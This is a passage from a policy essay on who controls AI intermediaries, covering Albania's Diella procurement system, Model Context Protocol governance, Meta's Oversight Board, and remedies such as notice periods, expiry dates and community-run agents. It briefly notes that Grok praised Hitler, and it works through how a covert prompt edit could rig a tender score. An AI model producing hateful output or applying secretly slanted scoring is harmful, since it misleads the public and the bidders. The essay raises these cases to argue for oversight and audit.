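People who can change software might take bribes, even though the software itself does not. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with Microsoft, and the system uses a language model from OpenAI. AKSHI can presumably change Diella's instructions and the documents it searches, while the American companies control the model. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so he has the formal authority. At the launch, Reuters reported that the government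 had not explained what human oversight there would be or how it would prevent manipulation.

In December 2025 a court put AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest at the request of special anti-corruption prosecutors, who suspected them of rigging tenders. House arrest is not a conviction, and the reported accusations concerned the agency's own contracts rather than Diella. Still, the case shows why it matters who maintains the system, because if the suspicions were correct, the government had given the job of cleaning up tenders to an agency whose leaders were rigging them.

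A small change to a model's prompt could change who wins a tender. Suppose price counts for 60% of the marks and experience for 40%. One company scores 90 on price and 60 on experience, for a total of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78. Its rival scores 70 and 95, which totals 80, and should win. If somebody edits the prompt so that the model raises the first company's experience score from 60 to 66, that company wins with 80.4. The published weights would stay the same, so the rival would have little reason to suspect anything.

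If an evaluator takes a bribe, other panel members who have read the same bids can act as witnesses. Changing an AI system's prompt could leave better evidence, because an auditor can run the same bids through the old and new prompts and compare the results. But this only works if someone outside AKSHI has copies of both prompts.

### Who decides on the Model Context Protocol

To file her appeal, the care worker's agent has to connect to the agency's systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for such connections. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Gamba and colleagues point out that the protocol determines what counts as a tool an agent may use, which data may flow and what permission this requires.

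Votes at the Agentic AI Foundation depend largely on money. According to its *Members* page, eight Platinum members each pay at least $350,000 and have a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay at least $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that an AWS executive chairs the board and a Shopify executive represents the Gold members.

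The Agentic AI Foundation had 190 members by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as associates, but they cannot vote. Nevada's benefits agency could therefore join as a non-voting associate, while Google, which supplies the agency's appeals tool, has a vote.

Gamba and colleagues treat the Governing Board as the binding authority. That seems right for budgets and membership, but under the Model Context Protocol's governance document, two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision about the protocol. Both work for Anthropic. Den Delimarsky became the second in April, according to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026). They hold these positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat.

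The two leads and six other people, including employees of AWS and OpenAI, are the Core Maintainers, who steer the protocol. Only the leads can propose changes to the governance rules. A change needs approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, currently six of the eight, and from a Linux Foundation company. The leads can also appoint and remove Core Maintainers, so in principle they could replace people who vote against them.

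In practice they have good reasons for restraint. Under the rules, they are expected to explain their decisions publicly, and the protocol has an open licence, so a dissatisfied company could copy it and develop its own version. But a copy is useful only if enough agents and websites adopt it, and Google or Microsoft could achieve that far more easily than a group of benefit claimants could.

Suppose someone proposes requiring every agent to identify itself to the websites it visits. Agencies might support this as a way to manage large numbers of appeals, while a claimants' union might worry that offices would handle appeals filed by agents last. The union could read the discussion and comment, but it could not vote on the proposal or appeal the decision. Gamba and colleagues want user groups to have formal standing and a way to challenge decisions that harm users. They note that the Internet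 Architecture Board, which oversees internet standards, already says that protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict.

### Facebook's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, tried to limit its own power over rules in 2020 by creating an Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts. Stanger calls the board the most serious experiment in self-regulation any platform has attempted, and puts its funding at more than $200 million.

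The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. In 2021 the board upheld Trump's suspension but objected that it had no end date, and the company then set a term of two years. Meta also accepted a recommendation to tell people which rule their post had broken.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and rewrote its speech rules. Stanger says Zuckerberg neither consulted nor warned Meta's Oversight Board. In April the board criticised the changes as hasty, but it could not reverse them. It could correct Meta's decision in an individual case, but the rule would still apply to everyone else. The Australian tribunal that cancelled individual Robodebts was limited in the same way.

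Stanger concludes that when a company sets up a body to oversee it, the company keeps control of that body's remit and lifespan. A remedy for AI intermediaries should therefore improve on the board by covering changes to the rules and by preventing the people it restrains from cancelling it.

### Notice, votes and expiry dates

Advance notice is the easiest remedy to introduce. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public contracts to require suppliers to be open about how they update their models. An agency could add a rule that any change to the instructions on who qualifies for benefits must be published 30 days before it takes effect. Unions and legal-aid groups could then test the new wording on old cases.

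A waiting period can also delay repairs. If a new line causes wrong refusals, the agency should not have to wait 30 days to remove it. A sensible exception would let the agency immediately return to the last published version, while any other change would still have to wait.

Notice of a rule change works best when someone who receives it can also stop the change. Notice would have given Meta's board a chance to object in January 2025, but Meta could have gone ahead anyway. Grok's instruction about politically incorrect claims was public before the bot praised Hitler, and publishing it did not prevent the incident.

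The public can also help write a model's principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The researchers trained one model on the results and another on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This is evidence that ordinary people can write usable principles.

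But Anthropic decided to hold the exercise, turned the public's statements into principles, and chose what to do with them. It later added one of these principles, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Because the company can ignore such an exercise, it shares the Oversight Board's main weakness. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest requiring regulators to adopt a citizens' assembly's recommendations on AI or publicly explain why not. This would be an improvement, but Meta already had to respond to its board's recommendations, and that did not help with a change the board had not heard about.

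Legislative approval does better on both points, because a supplier cannot abolish a legislature and a law can cover changes to rules. It is slower, and legislators cannot vote on every edit to a prompt, but they could decide which kinds of change need their approval. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose something similar, with stricter duties as AI takes on more consequential work. For example, a court that moves from AI research memos to AI bail recommendations would automatically have to tell the people affected, keep full records, and guarantee human sign-off and appeals.

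A state legislature can control its own agency's prompt much more easily than a national developer's training, and giving the legislature more control than that may be wrong. A legislature that wrote the principles for every chatbot could make their answers to voters favour the majority party. It makes more sense for elected representatives to approve an instruction about benefits, which is already public policy, than to approve the instructions for a citizen's private agent.

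Expiry dates shift the burden from people who want to stop something to people who want to continue it. In Stanger's imagined historical society, the AI is retired after three years unless the board renews it. If Meta's speech rules had needed the Oversight Board's approval every three years, Zuckerberg would have had to negotiate with it, unless he could remove the requirement first.

A slanted instruction added at a random point in a three-year contract will last 18 months on average before the next renewal. At 4,750 wrong refusals a year, that is 7,125 people. Expiry is therefore a useful backstop for audits but a poor replacement for them. Expiry also works only if the agency can manage without the tool. If none of its referees can still write a ruling without it, the legislature will renew the contract whatever the auditor has found.

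### Agents that a community runs

The remaining remedy lets people change the rules they live under. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider imagines an online community that writes a constitution in ordinary language for an AI agent with administrative powers. Members could vote to change the constitution, and a large enough majority could override the agent.

Schneider used to think such communities needed conventional software to apply voting rules mechanically. But that software required plugins that few people could build, and technical staff sometimes ignored or delayed what members had decided. An agent that follows instructions in plain English could reduce members' dependence on those staff. Schneider reaches this conclusion reluctantly, since language models are biased and do not always give the same answer twice. A simple program should probably still count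 the votes, because a model that misread "two-thirds" could keep members from ever correcting the mistake.

A claimants' union could run an agent like this for its members, who could vote on how hard it should press appeals and whether it should pool their refusal letters. But employers and taxpayers also have a stake in a benefits agency's own tool, and claimants should not be able to vote themselves eligible. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) proposes a more suitable model for such a tool, in which people set and record each agent's objectives, humans lead the audits, and several independent centres share authority.

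The union's agent would only partly pass the Oversight Board test. The members could change its prompt, its documents and its permissions, and no company could cancel their vote. But if the union rented the model, the developer could retrain it, change the terms or withdraw it. An open-weight model would avoid this if the union could pay for computers and someone to maintain them. Either way, the agency would decide whether to let the agent file an appeal.
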